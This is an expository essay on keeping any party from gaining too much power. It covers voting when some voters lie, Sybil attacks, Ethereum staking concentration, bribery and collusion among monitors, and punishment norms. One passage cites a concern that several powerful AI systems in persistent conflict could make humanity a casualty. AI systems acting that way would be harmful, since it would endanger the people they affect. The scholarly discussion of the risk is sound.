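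Having nearly equal power does not always protect a party from being expelled. When powers are nearly equal and a majority decides, the model's stable coalitions have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on. Five nearly equal villages are not stable, because three of them can expel the other two and then hold together for the reason just given. Courts, treaties or allies outside the valley might protect the other two, but the model leaves these out by assuming that promises are not binding and exiles never return.

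### Voting when some of the voters lie

Before the others can act against a violator, they have to agree that there was a violation, and some of the voters may be on the violator's side. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In the paper, generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. A system has Byzantine fault tolerance if its honest members still agree on one decision when up to *f* of its *n* members lie, stay silent or tell different members different things.

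The usual limit on *f* follows from counting votes. Say that a decision requires *q* votes, a number called the quorum.

1. The *f* liars may never vote. The honest members must be able to decide without them, so *q* can be at most *n* − *f*.
2. Any two groups of *q* voters have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. If all of these were liars, they could vote "guilty" in one group and "innocent" in the other, and both groups would believe they had a valid decision. The overlap must therefore be larger than *f*.
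3. Putting *q* = *n* − *f* into the overlap gives 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* > *f*, which simplifies to *n* > 3*f*.

So the liars must make up less than a third of the members. With four villages and one liar, *q* is 3. Any two groups of three villages share at least two, and at least one of those two is honest. An honest village does not vote both ways, so the groups cannot reach opposite decisions. With three villages and one liar, *q* is 2, and two pairs may have only the liar in common. One honest village could then try to shut a sluice while the other believes they agreed to leave it open.

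The one-third bound assumes that messages may take arbitrarily long, so nobody can tell a dishonest member who refuses to answer from an honest one whose messages are delayed. If messages arrive within a known time and carry unforgeable signatures, members can compare what each of them received and expose anyone who signed contradictory statements. An honest majority is then enough. Signatures without the time limit do not remove the one-third bound. An honest majority is also enough if faulty members only fall silent and never lie, or if tamper-proof hardware stops them from signing two contradictory votes.

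A higher quorum makes contradictory decisions harder to produce but makes it easier to block a decision. Among 100 members with a quorum of 67, up to 33 liars can do neither. With a quorum of 90, even 79 liars cannot produce contradictory decisions, but 11 silent members can prevent any decision. The higher quorum suits permission to use something very dangerous, where doing nothing is safe, but is poorly suited to emergency action.

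One third also appears in the table of power shares, but this is a coincidence. The Byzantine bound concerns whether a group can reach a decision, not whether it can enforce one. A village with a fifth of the votes but sixty of the hundred fighters can lose the vote to close its sluice and still keep it open.

### Keeping a limit in force

A party that starts below a limit on its share of power will eventually pass it if it keeps growing faster than the others. Suppose one party has 5 per cent of all power and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 10 per cent. The ratio of its power to everyone else's starts at 5/95 and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.10, or about 1.18, each year. At a one-third share the ratio is 1/2, which is 9.5 times the starting value, so the party reaches one third in ln 9.5 / ln 1.18, or about 13.5 years. It passes 14 per cent after about seven years and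 50 per cent in less than eighteen.

This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and no single year looks like an emergency. If the others need three years to break the party up or slow it down, and one third is the point of no return, they have to start when the party reaches about 23 per cent. It is hard to persuade everyone to act then, because the party has done nothing except succeed.

Whoever sets a limit also has to decide what to measure. A limit on soldiers encourages spending on drones, and a limit on land does not restrict money. Limits on the computing power of AI developers have the same problem. Separate parties may also act as one because they have a common owner, owe money to the same lender or depend on the same supplier. A limit that counts each of them separately will not restrict their combined power.

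Conversely, one party can pose as many, which is called the Sybil problem. John Douceur of Microsoft Research gave it that name in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He argued that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. If a network tests each claimed member with a hard puzzle, a party with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten members. If the tests take place at different times, it can reuse the same computers and pass as any number. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones fails once enough of them are fakes. Under the 3 per cent limit in the table, one owner could use five shell companies to hold nearly 15 per cent.

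One way to stop a party from gaining votes by splitting up is to allocate votes by resources instead of by party. Ten members with 1 per cent each then have the same weight as one member with 10 per cent. But this also removes the limit on each party's power, since a party with 40 per cent of the resource has 40 per cent of the votes however many names it uses. Enforcing such a limit requires a register of who the parties are, and whoever keeps the register can admit fakes or turn away rivals. States are hard to fake, so this problem is milder among them than among companies or software agents.

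### Removing the powerful in Athens and in foraging bands

Classical Athens asked its citizens whom they wanted gone instead of measuring anyone's power. Once a year the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, citizens voted about two months later by handing in pieces of broken pottery, each with a name scratched on it. In Plutarch's account, if at least 6,000 people voted, the man with the most votes had to leave for ten years. He kept his property and citizenship. Nobody had to accuse him of anything, and he had no chance to defend himself. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, traditionally attributed to Aristotle, places the first ostracism in the early 480s BC and explains the law as a response to suspicion of powerful men.

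The procedure addressed *p* directly by giving everyone who feared the same man a fixed day on which to act, with almost no risk or effort. Its weakness was that the strongest man could use it too. In the 440s the Athenians ostracised Thucydides, son of Melesias, who led the opposition to Pericles, and Pericles had no comparable rival afterwards. Some voting also appears to have been organised. Archaeologists found about 190 potsherds bearing the name of Themistocles in a well near the Acropolis, apparently written by only fourteen people. The last ostracism, around 416 BC, went wrong, according to Plutarch, when Nicias and Alcibiades, the two likeliest targets, combined their followers against a third politician, Hyperbolus.

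The anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected ethnographers' reports on several dozen small-scale societies in a 1993 article, and developed his argument in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). In his account, foragers are equal because the rest of the group acts together against anyone who tries to dominate, an arrangement he calls a reverse dominance hierarchy. The group begins with criticism and ridicule, then ignores the offender's orders or moves away from him, and in extreme cases expels or kills him.

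In a band of twenty adults of similar strength, each has a share of 5 per cent, and with *r* = 1 any two can stop a third. Hunting weapons and the chance to attack someone asleep probably lower *r* further. Everyone knows everyone, so a Sybil is impossible and a secret alliance is difficult. However, Boehm was looking for deliberate levelling, so his reports are weak evidence of how often it failed. Mobility and the lack of storable wealth could also explain some of the equality without it. Few of these advantages carry over to large societies, where a leader can store wealth and pay guards.

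### Stake in Ethereum

On the Ethereum blockchain, power is measurable and has known thresholds. Validators lock up, or "stake", the blockchain's currency, ether, and vote on new blocks in proportion to their stake. A block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the stake approve it. Anyone who controls more than a third can therefore prevent new blocks from becoming final, and anyone with two thirds can finalise whatever they like.

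In June 2022 the staking service Lido held 32 per cent of all staked ether, and Fortune (2022) reported that critics feared for the network's security. By June 2026 its share had fallen to 20.7 per cent, according to Four Pillars, a research firm that may itself hold ether or run nodes. Lido's stake had more than doubled, to 8.6 million ether, but the total grew much faster as institutions began to stake. Unequal growth, which can push a party over a limit, moved Lido further from one in this case.

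It has also produced a new large holder, the company Bitmine, which had staked 410,000 ether in December 2025 and 5.07 million by late September 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum staking hits record as yields fall and Solana activity grows* (2026). The later figure is about 11.6 per cent of the 43.8 million ether staked in total. Bitmine's share and Lido's June share add up to a little over 32 per cent, just short of the third needed to stall the network. The exchanges Binance and Coinbase each held around 7.5 per cent of staked ether in an older count by BeInCrypto. If either still has a similar share, it could stall the network by acting together with Bitmine and Lido.

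Adding shares together like this overstates Lido's power, because Lido distributes its stake among many operators who run the machines. Like the ruler's administrators, they might refuse an order to attack the network. Lido also caps the stake in its module for community operators, and in its report for the last quarter of 2025 it said the module had reached a new ceiling of 5 per cent. This ceiling restrains a pool of mostly small operators within Lido, but not Lido itself. The module offers better terms for an operator's first few validators, which would reward anyone who posed as several operators. Lido evaluates applications for these terms, and by January 2026 it had approved 345 out of 482.

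A large holder could also increase its share of the votes by staking ether it already owns. EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (2026) reports that only 36.32 per cent of all ether was staked at the latest reading. Ethereum slows such an increase by making new stake queue, which gives everyone else some warning. Four Pillars put the wait at more than fifty days.

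Estimates of concentration can differ widely even on a public ledger. *Ethereum Client-Diversität*, by the journalist Adrian, describes a September snapshot of the software that Ethereum's validators run. One tracker put the share of a program called Teku at 99.83 per cent, another put it at 53.86 per cent, and a third showed a different program, Lighthouse, leading with 51.32 per cent. The method behind the highest figure had become inaccurate after an upgrade, though the website still labelled the figure as updated daily. These shares matter because a bug in software that runs more than a third of validators can stop blocks from becoming final, even if the validators belong to thousands of unconnected people who never meant to act together.

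Adrian also describes a proposal to give validators fresh cryptographic keys every day. This would protect their privacy by hiding the links between deposits, voting and withdrawals, but analysts use those links to work out who controls how much. A scheme that provides both privacy and limits on power needs a way to show that nobody is over the limit without revealing who owns what.

### What a limit costs

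Large organisations often produce more cheaply than small ones, so a limit on size can make everyone poorer. Staking itself encourages concentration, and Bankless describes staking markets as tending towards winner-take-all outcomes. A limit may also leave the members who accept it weaker against an outsider who does not. Suppose that the members grow by 10 per cent a year and the outsider by 12 per cent. An outsider that starts with 40 per cent of the members' combined power has 57 per cent after twenty years. If the members can never use more than half of their combined power against the outsider, and neither attack nor defence has an advantage, they could win at the start but would lose after twenty years.

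How serious this objection is depends on *r*. If defenders have a threefold advantage, the same half of the members' power can hold off an outsider one and a half times as strong as all of them together, and they can safely grow more slowly for a long time. The objection is much stronger if attackers have the advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour a world with several powerful AI systems over one with a single such system, but they concede that humanity could become a casualty of persistent conflict among several, and that enough conflict might reverse their judgement.

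Limiting control instead of size avoids some of the cost. A single large plant can keep its economies of scale while several parties have to approve what it makes, as in Deudney's proposal for nuclear weapons. This makes decisions slower, because a quorum high enough to prevent misuse also lets a few members block an urgent decision. The plant is also a very valuable target, and a secret alliance large enough to form a quorum would control all of it. Joint control doesn't stop an outsider from building their own plant, so the limit has to cover every party strong enough to matter, including those with the least reason to join.

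## Who monitors the monitors?

A limit on power restrains the strong only if somebody notices and reports violations. Monitors can deter violations even if they miss most of them. Suppose a violation is worth *g* to the party that commits it and monitors catch it with probability *q*. A party they catch forfeits *g* and loses a further *L* as a penalty. The average return on a violation is (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*, so a violation brings no gain on average if *q* is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*). If *g* is 10 and *L* is 40, monitors need to catch only one violation in five.

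### The price of silence

Once a monitor has the evidence, the violator stands to lose both the gain of 10 and the penalty of 40, and would pay up to 50 for silence. Economists have known since Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime that heavy penalties can replace frequent inspections, which saves money on monitors. But heavier penalties also raise the largest possible bribe, *g* + *L*. When the penalty is only just large enough to deter, this bribe equals *g*/*q*, so if monitors catch half as many violations, the penalty has to rise and the largest bribe doubles.

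| Penalty (*L*) for a violation worth 10 | Share of violations that monitors must catch | Most that a caught violator would pay for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 50 |
| 90 | 10% | 100 |
| 490 | 2% | 500 |

Deterrence can survive bribery if monitors demand the full 50 every time, because violators then lose as much as they would by paying the fine. But if the two sides settle on 25, a violation brings in 10 and costs an average of 5 in bribes, so it is profitable. Monitors would have to catch 40 per cent of violations for the average bribe to cancel the gain. A bribe also leaves the violation in place, which matters a great deal if the violation is storing a pathogen.

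Hiring a second monitor to watch the first creates an opportunity for a larger bribe. Suppose the first monitor's job is worth 200 to him, and he loses both the job and the bribe if the second monitor catches him. By the same formula, the second monitor has to catch him one time in five to deter him. But once caught, he would pay up to 250 for the second monitor's silence. A third monitor who watches the second on the same terms could ask for 1,250, and the figure grows fivefold with each further level. People lower down may not have that much money, but then they can't pay such large penalties either.

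The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He thought enforcement was possible even though "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", because many rules are already tolerably well enforced. Some guardians, whom he called "intervenors", are honest and powerful enough to discipline the others. Voters can also act as the top level of guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption.

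He gives an example that needs neither. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation and prosecuted the corrupt members. Exposing them advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. The regress ended because somebody with the power to act gained more from exposing the corruption than from joining it. It is useful to look for such a person in any scheme without a trusted guardian, though the example doesn't show how to make sure one exists.

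### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the economist Jean Tirole studied how monitors come to collude with the people they monitor inside ordinary organisations. He describes an owner, a worker who makes pieces, and an engineer who samples them and counts the faulty ones. The owner sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the owner can also see every payment between the worker and the engineer, the solution is easy. The owner pays the engineer a flat wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and bases the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

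The worker can ruin this arrangement by secretly paying the engineer. Suppose the worker loses 20 if the engineer reports the faults. The engineer earns the same whatever he reports, so if the worker pays him 5 to stay quiet, both are better off. Fining the engineer for faults doesn't help, because it gives him his own reason to hide them. In Tirole's extreme case, where the engineer can always understate the faults and the owner can observe nothing else about quality, no wage makes the engineer worth hiring.

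Tirole's 1986 formal model is less bleak. The supervisor in it can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so the owner can still make monitoring work by rewarding the supervisor for damaging evidence. The reward has to match the largest bribe the worker would pay to have the evidence buried. In the factory example, this means paying the engineer about 20 for each damaging report.

Most hidden rewards in organisations are non-monetary. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found it very hard to get information about workshops from foremen in the French tobacco monopoly because they usually sided with their employees. Tirole infers that long relationships help sustain such coalitions, which he thinks partly explains why organisations use outside consultants and states rotate civil servants. The inference also fits the case of the neighbour on the river who was bribed season after season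 to misread a gauge.

A violator can also pay a monitor not to look at all, before there is any evidence to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include such agreements. They would be hard for anyone else to prove, since a monitor who never looked has no evidence to destroy.

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed a way out of the regress for teams whose members are tempted to shirk. They suggested making the monitor the owner, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. An owner who lets somebody shirk loses money, so nobody has to watch the owner. Tirole accepts that this can work if the owner doesn't mind bearing all the risk and the results of the work show up fully in money. The economist David Rahman objects that an owner who pays the worker afterwards would rather not confirm that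 the worker earned anything, unless the two expect to deal with each other again.

Making the monitor an owner works poorly for preventing catastrophes, because preventing a pandemic, for example, produces no profit for the monitor to keep. On the river, the five villages could give the gauge reader everything they harvest above a fixed allowance, and no village could then afford to bribe him to ignore wasted water. But that would make him a landlord richer than all of them, which a limit on individual power is supposed to prevent.

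### Rings of guards and networks of neighbours

The alternative closest to mutual monitoring arranges the monitors in a ring instead of a line. In Hurwicz's version, guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Three guards are enough, and nobody is at the top. Hurwicz says the ring succeeds if watching somebody is enough to make that person behave truthfully.

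If each of the three guards expects the next to report him, all of them behave honestly and nobody gains by being the first to cheat. But if guard 1 steals 30 coins and gives 10 to each of the others, nobody is left to report the theft. Both outcomes are stable, and the ring doesn't determine which one occurs. Guard 1 may even need to bribe only guard 2, because guard 3 can see that guard 2 reported nothing but may not know whether there was anything to report.

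Cooperation is easier to sustain when group members can see more of what the others do. *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2012) studies groups in which each member can see the actions of only some of the others. Each member contributes to a common effort until he sees someone fall short, then stops for good. Members who see him stop do the same, so news of the first violation spreads without anyone reporting it.

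If everyone is equally well monitored, the amount of cooperation a group can sustain depends on a single number. This number is the sum, over all periods, of how many members have learned of a violation by then, with later periods weighted less because people care less about them. Here is the calculation for five villages, counting the four that did not cheat. As before, *d* is the weight villagers put on next season relative to this one.

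| Who can see each sluice | Villages that know by the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th seasons | Total if *d* = 0.5 | Total if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four other villages | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Two neighbours in a ring | 2, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 38 |
| One neighbour in a ring | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.75 | 34.4 |

Patient villages lose little by using a ring with the fewest possible links, because news eventually reaches everyone, but impatient villages lose more than half of the total. Wolitzky proves that adding links to a fixed network lets every member sustain more cooperation, and that more central members cooperate more.

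Uncertainty about who is watching reduces cooperation. Two neighbours who always see a sluice support more cooperation than four who all see it half of the time and all miss it the other half, even though the average number of watchers is the same. Larger groups typically cooperate more when every member gets the full benefit regardless of group size, because more people learn of a violation, but smaller groups typically do better when members have to divide the benefit. Safety from a pandemic is closer to a benefit that everyone gets in full, which is mildly encouraging for schemes with many parties.

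The model's main limitation here is that nobody in it can take a bribe. A member either sees an action perfectly or doesn't see it, and responds to what he sees by changing his own conduct. Real monitors can see a violation and act as if they hadn't. Adding links still helps, because a violator has to bribe each additional witness. Changing who watches whom can also help. Wolitzky's calculation depends on how fast news spreads and doesn't require the same pairs to keep watching each other. Villages could therefore reassign gauge readers every season, which would break up the long relationships that worried Tirole without necessarily slowing the news much.

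### Planting violations to test the monitor

A report that nothing is wrong looks the same whether the monitor checked carefully, didn't check or took a bribe. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a way to tell a careful monitor from a lazy one. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays a bonus for either result, a mismatch or a match, Bob will report that result without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

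Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On other nights, she pays him only if he reports none.

Suppose Ann takes money from the till on one night in ten, and counting it takes Bob effort worth 1 unit of pay. She pays him 10 for reporting her planted shortfall and 1.11 for correctly reporting that the till balances. If he counts, he earns an average of 2 a night, or 1 after subtracting his effort. If he doesn't count and always reports a mismatch, or always reports a balanced till, he also averages 1. Raising both payments slightly makes counting his best choice. If Ann takes money on only one night in a hundred, the reward for reporting the shortfall has to rise to 100.

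Organisations already test their monitors with staged situations. Rahman mentions airport security officials who superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and American government investigators who smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test its patrols. Police departments in Oakland and New York dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount. These tests can deter misconduct even if they are rare, because an officer cannot be sure whether a given wallet is a test.

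Rahman acknowledges that collusion is the weak point. In his more formal example, a principal secretly tells a worker, Friday, to work on most days and shirk on some, and pays a monitor, Robinson, for correctly reporting which it was. If Friday tells Robinson his instructions, neither has to make any effort. The contract can even discourage reports of real violations. Suppose a waiter steals from Ann's till and convinces Bob that he did it. Bob knows that Ann did not take the money, so he gets paid only if he reports that nothing is missing. Ann could also pay for proof of real thefts, but she would need evidence that Bob cannot fabricate.

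Planted tests also leave a smaller version of the regress, because everybody has to trust whoever plants them. Among mutual monitors, the tester could warn its allies or test only its rivals. Some violations are also hard to imitate safely. Ann can put her money back in the till, but a realistic test of whether inspectors would find a dangerous pathogen cannot use a real one.

### Making bribes hard to negotiate

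In *Making Corruption Harder*, Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang (2017) study how to prevent the bargain between the monitor and the violator. Their monitor sees every crime but will destroy the evidence for a bribe. The authorities detect some false reports, and a monitor who is caught loses his wage, so the more he earns, the more it costs to bribe him. The authorities can prevent bribes by paying all monitors well, but this is expensive.

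The violation is again worth 10, and a violator whom the monitor reports loses 50 in total. If the authorities detect one false report in five, a monitor who earns 50 risks an average loss of 10 by taking a bribe. He will not accept a bribe of less than 10, which is the whole gain from the violation. Deterrence therefore costs 50 per monitor.

Now suppose that the authorities secretly pay one monitor in five a wage of 50 and the rest nothing beyond what keeps them in the job. A violator who offers 10 is safe with every monitor but makes no profit. A violator who offers almost nothing will succeed with four monitors in five and lose 50 with the fifth, so his average loss of 10 cancels the 10 he gains from the violation. Neither offer makes the violation profitable, but the average wage has fallen from 50 to 10. With the best possible spread of wages, it falls to about 5.4.

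These savings depend on monitors being unable to prove what they earn, because a poorly paid monitor would like to show the violator his payslip and agree on a small bribe. Random pay can also backfire. Some monitors have scruples that violators cannot see, so violators are already unsure how much to offer. Ortner and Chassang show that random pay helps if strong reluctance to take bribes is rarer among monitors than weak reluctance, but that a fixed wage is better if strong reluctance is more common.

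They compare the well-paid minority to undercover police. In a New York operation called Ampscam, officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. Contractors could not tell real inspectors from officers, so they had to either offer a bribe that anyone would accept or risk arrest.

A newer scheme uses secret prizes instead of secret wages. In an example from *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026), a developer stands to make £10 million from a hotel, and an auditor may find evidence that it would damage wildlife. The regulator could outbid any bribe by offering the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence. Instead, it gives the developer and the auditor each a secret number between 0 and 1. If the auditor produces the evidence, both reveal their numbers, and the holder of the higher number wins £10.1 million if it is at least twice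 the lower one. The prize is paid half of the time, so the average cost is £5.05 million.

Suppose they consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10 million equally. A player with the highest possible number would win the prize half of the time, which is worth £5.05 million on average, so they would refuse the £5 million. The other player can work this out, and knows that anybody still willing to split must have a lower number. A player with the next number down now has the best number among those willing to split, so they would refuse too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number in turn, until nobody agrees.

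This simple version fails if a criminal organisation can collect both numbers and tell the players when to make a deal. Stapenhurst and Clausen fix this by randomising the fraction as well, and prove that the scheme then defeats any method of negotiation. They also show that the cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of monitors. This is a strong argument for having several people watch each party, but it is still theory. It requires a regulator who deals honestly and can pay multimillion-pound prizes, players who cannot prove which numbers they hold, and evidence that is impossible, or at least expensive, to fake. On the regulator's honesty, Stapenhurst and Clausen point to casinos, which stay credible by using certified algorithms and submitting to inspections by gaming commissions, an approach that puts another monitor over the regulator.

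Violators can also use threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, consider monitors who fear retaliation if they report. If the authorities act only when they receive a report, the violator knows whom to blame. The authorities can protect the monitor by making their response less informative, for example by also inspecting some places that nobody has reported. The violator then can't be certain that an inspection means the monitor reported him. In villages with one gauge reader per sluice, this protection may matter more than money, since everybody knows who the reader is.

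### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Two field experiments show some of these problems in practice. Both dealt with violations that monitors could easily overlook, though neither tested random pay.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have regular environmental audits. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) on a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the existing system, and the researchers and the state regulator changed four things for the rest:

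- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of reductions at the worst polluters.

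Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The experiment tested the four changes together and cannot separate their effects, but all of them weakened the plant's influence over its auditor. The new system needed only one more level of monitoring, because the people repeating the measurements didn't depend on the plants, and the researchers and the regulator wanted accurate results. If the regulator had been colluding with the plants, repeating a fifth of the readings would have been useless.

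### Village roads in Indonesia

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compares outside audits with monitoring by the people affected. He studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages, to estimate how much the villages had really spent. The difference between this estimate and the official accounts was the missing expenditure.

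Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. In some randomly chosen villages, Olken had officials announce before construction began that the project was certain to be audited and that the results would be read out at a village meeting. Missing expenditure fell by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent of the cost. In other villages, he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for their spending. Some of these villages also received forms for anonymous comments.

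The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent and reduced missing wages, but they had little effect on the total amount that went missing because most of the money went on materials. A worker whose pay disappears loses his own money and has a good reason to complain, whereas missing gravel gives everybody a slightly worse road, and each villager can leave the complaint to somebody else. The comment forms reduced missing expenditure only where schools handed them out. Neighbourhood heads, who distributed them elsewhere, could choose people friendly to the project.

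Guaranteeing an audit did not come close to eliminating the losses. In the deterrence condition, *q* is the chance of a penalty, and an audit leads to one only if the auditors find proof and somebody acts on it. In Olken's villages, auditors mostly found procedural faults, which would rarely support a prosecution. If only one audit in ten led to a penalty, *q* would be 10 per cent even with every project audited, half of what is needed to deter the violation worth 10. Officials also adapted, and more of their relatives got jobs on the projects in the audited villages.

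### Audits without an outsider

On this evidence, outside audits work better than asking people to watch on everybody's behalf. But the Indonesian villagers were not mutual monitors in the full sense, because they were weaker than the officials they watched, had no engineers, and faced no punishment for staying silent. States or companies that inspect each other would be better equipped. They would still have the free-rider problem that the villagers had with the gravel, since a party that discovers a small violation has to take on the quarrel alone while everybody shares the benefit. Mutual monitoring is therefore likely to work best where the violation harms the watcher directly.

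The Gujarat reforms are easier to copy, because a lottery can do much of what the outsider did there. Suppose the five villages draw lots each season to decide who reads each gauge, pay the readers from a common store, and have a different village repeat one reading in five. No village can then choose or pay its own reader, and if the draw is held late enough, no village knows in advance whom to bribe.

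This works surprisingly well even against a conspiracy. If three villages are secretly allied and one of them over-draws, its reader has an even chance of coming from one of the two honest villages. If the reader is an accomplice, there is a one-in-five chance of a second reading, and two of the three villages that might carry it out are honest. The honest villages therefore discover about 57 per cent of the over-draws, nearly three times the 20 per cent in the first example. This assumes that they refuse bribes and that a reading leaves evidence the others cannot dismiss. They could still send only twenty people against thirty, and both villages would have to be willing to march.

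## Who punishes those who fail to punish?

Two villages are enough to march on a neighbour that takes too much water and shut its sluice, but each village would rather leave this to others. Suppose a village that marches loses 2 sacks of grain from missed field work, while shutting the sluice saves each of the four other villages 1 sack this season and every season after. If each village values a season's grain at nine tenths as much as the previous season's, the savings are worth 10 sacks to it. The two villages that march gain 8 sacks overall, and the two that stay at home gain 10.

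The villages that stay at home take only their own share of water, but they are second-order free riders, who keep the rule and leave others the burden of punishing those who break it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that cooperators who never punish can exploit. If people copy whichever neighbours are doing best, they will gradually copy the ones who stay at home, until nobody marches. Henrich and Boyd add that even when punishing brings the punisher some private benefit, punishment can become only moderately common.

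### Axelrod's norms and metanorms games

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in a 1986 article, *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. His norms game has 20 players. When a player defects, that player gains 3 and each of the others loses 1, the same payoffs as for the villages. Before deciding whether to defect, a player knows the chance that any given onlooker will see the defection, which is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each opportunity. An onlooker who sees a defection can punish it, in which case the onlooker loses 2 and the defector loses 9.

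Each player has two traits, "boldness" and "vengefulness". Players defect whenever their boldness is higher than the chance of being seen by an onlooker, and their vengefulness is the probability that they punish a defection they see. After four rounds, players with much better results than average leave two offspring with the same traits, those with much worse results leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change the traits.

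Punishment should deter defection if all 19 onlookers punish whatever they see. Each has a 2 per cent chance of seeing a defection, so the defector expects to lose 19 × 0.02 × 9 = 3.42, which is more than the gain of 3. But punishing lowers the punisher's own score while everybody benefits, so less vengeful players do better. Vengefulness falls, and bolder players then do better too. Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each, and got three quite different outcomes. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

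He then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish a violation. If an onlooker sees a defection and doesn't punish it, each of the other 18 players may notice and can punish the onlooker, losing 2 to make it lose 9. Staying silent saves the onlooker 2, so it does better to punish the defector when its expected loss from silence is more than 2. A 23 per cent chance of being punished by one other player is enough. If all 18 always punish the silence they notice, each needs only a 1.3 per cent chance of noticing.

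The norm took hold in all five runs of this metanorms game. Axelrod concluded that metanorms could prevent defections if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

### What happened when the simulation ran for longer

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. In the plain norms game, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. In the metanorms game, the norm was in place in nearly every run after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed later. Starting conditions made no difference in the long run, because mutation can eventually take the players from any state to any other.

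The norm's success causes its collapse. Once boldness is very low, the only remaining defections are those that hardly anybody can see, and anyone who ignores them is equally hard to catch. If each of 18 onlookers has a 1 per cent chance of noticing, a player who ignores a defection expects to lose 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.62 but avoids losing 2 by not punishing. Forgiving players therefore do better and spread, which makes ignoring defections even safer. If nobody defects for a while, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's results, and it can drift downwards by chance until the next defection goes largely unpunished.

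Galan and Izquierdo also changed Axelrod's assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the metanorms game | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| None | The norm usually collapses |
| Mutations a tenth as frequent | It collapses much sooner and recovers less often |
| Punishing silence costs both sides a tenth as much | It collapses quickly |
| Random pairs compete, and the better player of each pair reproduces | It collapses almost every time |
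| Defecting gains 10 instead of 3 | It holds in almost every run |

A million generations may be irrelevant to any real institution, but the norm collapses quickly when the penalties for silence are cut tenfold. An onlooker who punishes a defector still loses 2, but each player who punishes silence now inflicts a loss of only 0.9. Punishing the defector is therefore worthwhile only if the onlooker expects more than 2.2 players to punish silence, instead of 0.22. Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller penalties more realistic. They cite the observation that people may grumble at someone late for a meeting, but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about it. In Axelrod's version, a player can gain at most 3 by defecting in a round but can lose as much as 3,078 for failing to punish.

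More temptation helps keep vengefulness high because survival in this game depends on doing better than the others. When everybody is vengeful, a defector gains 3 while the others lose 1 each, which puts it 4 ahead. If everyone sees the defection, the defector loses 9 × 19 = 171 and each punisher loses 2, so punishment sets the defector back 169 relative to them. Defecting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that each onlooker sees it is below 4/169, or 2.4 per cent. With a gain of 10, this rises to 11/169, or 6.5 per cent. Players then commit defections that are easier to see, so silent onlookers get caught more often and vengefulness stays high.

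If this carries over to real institutions, a rule that nobody breaks for years may lose its enforcers without anyone noticing. The planted violations that keep inspectors alert could also reveal which parties fail to respond.

The metanorms game also assumes that a single trait determines how readily a player punishes defectors and how readily it punishes those who fail to punish them. If players could do one without the other, those who punished defectors but left it to others to punish the non-punishers would score higher than those who did both, and free riding would shift from the first kind of punishment to the second.

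### Does it help to add more levels?

A single strategy can punish defectors, those who fail to punish defectors, and so on without end. Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that such "moralistic" strategies can be stable in large groups if the punishment is severe enough.

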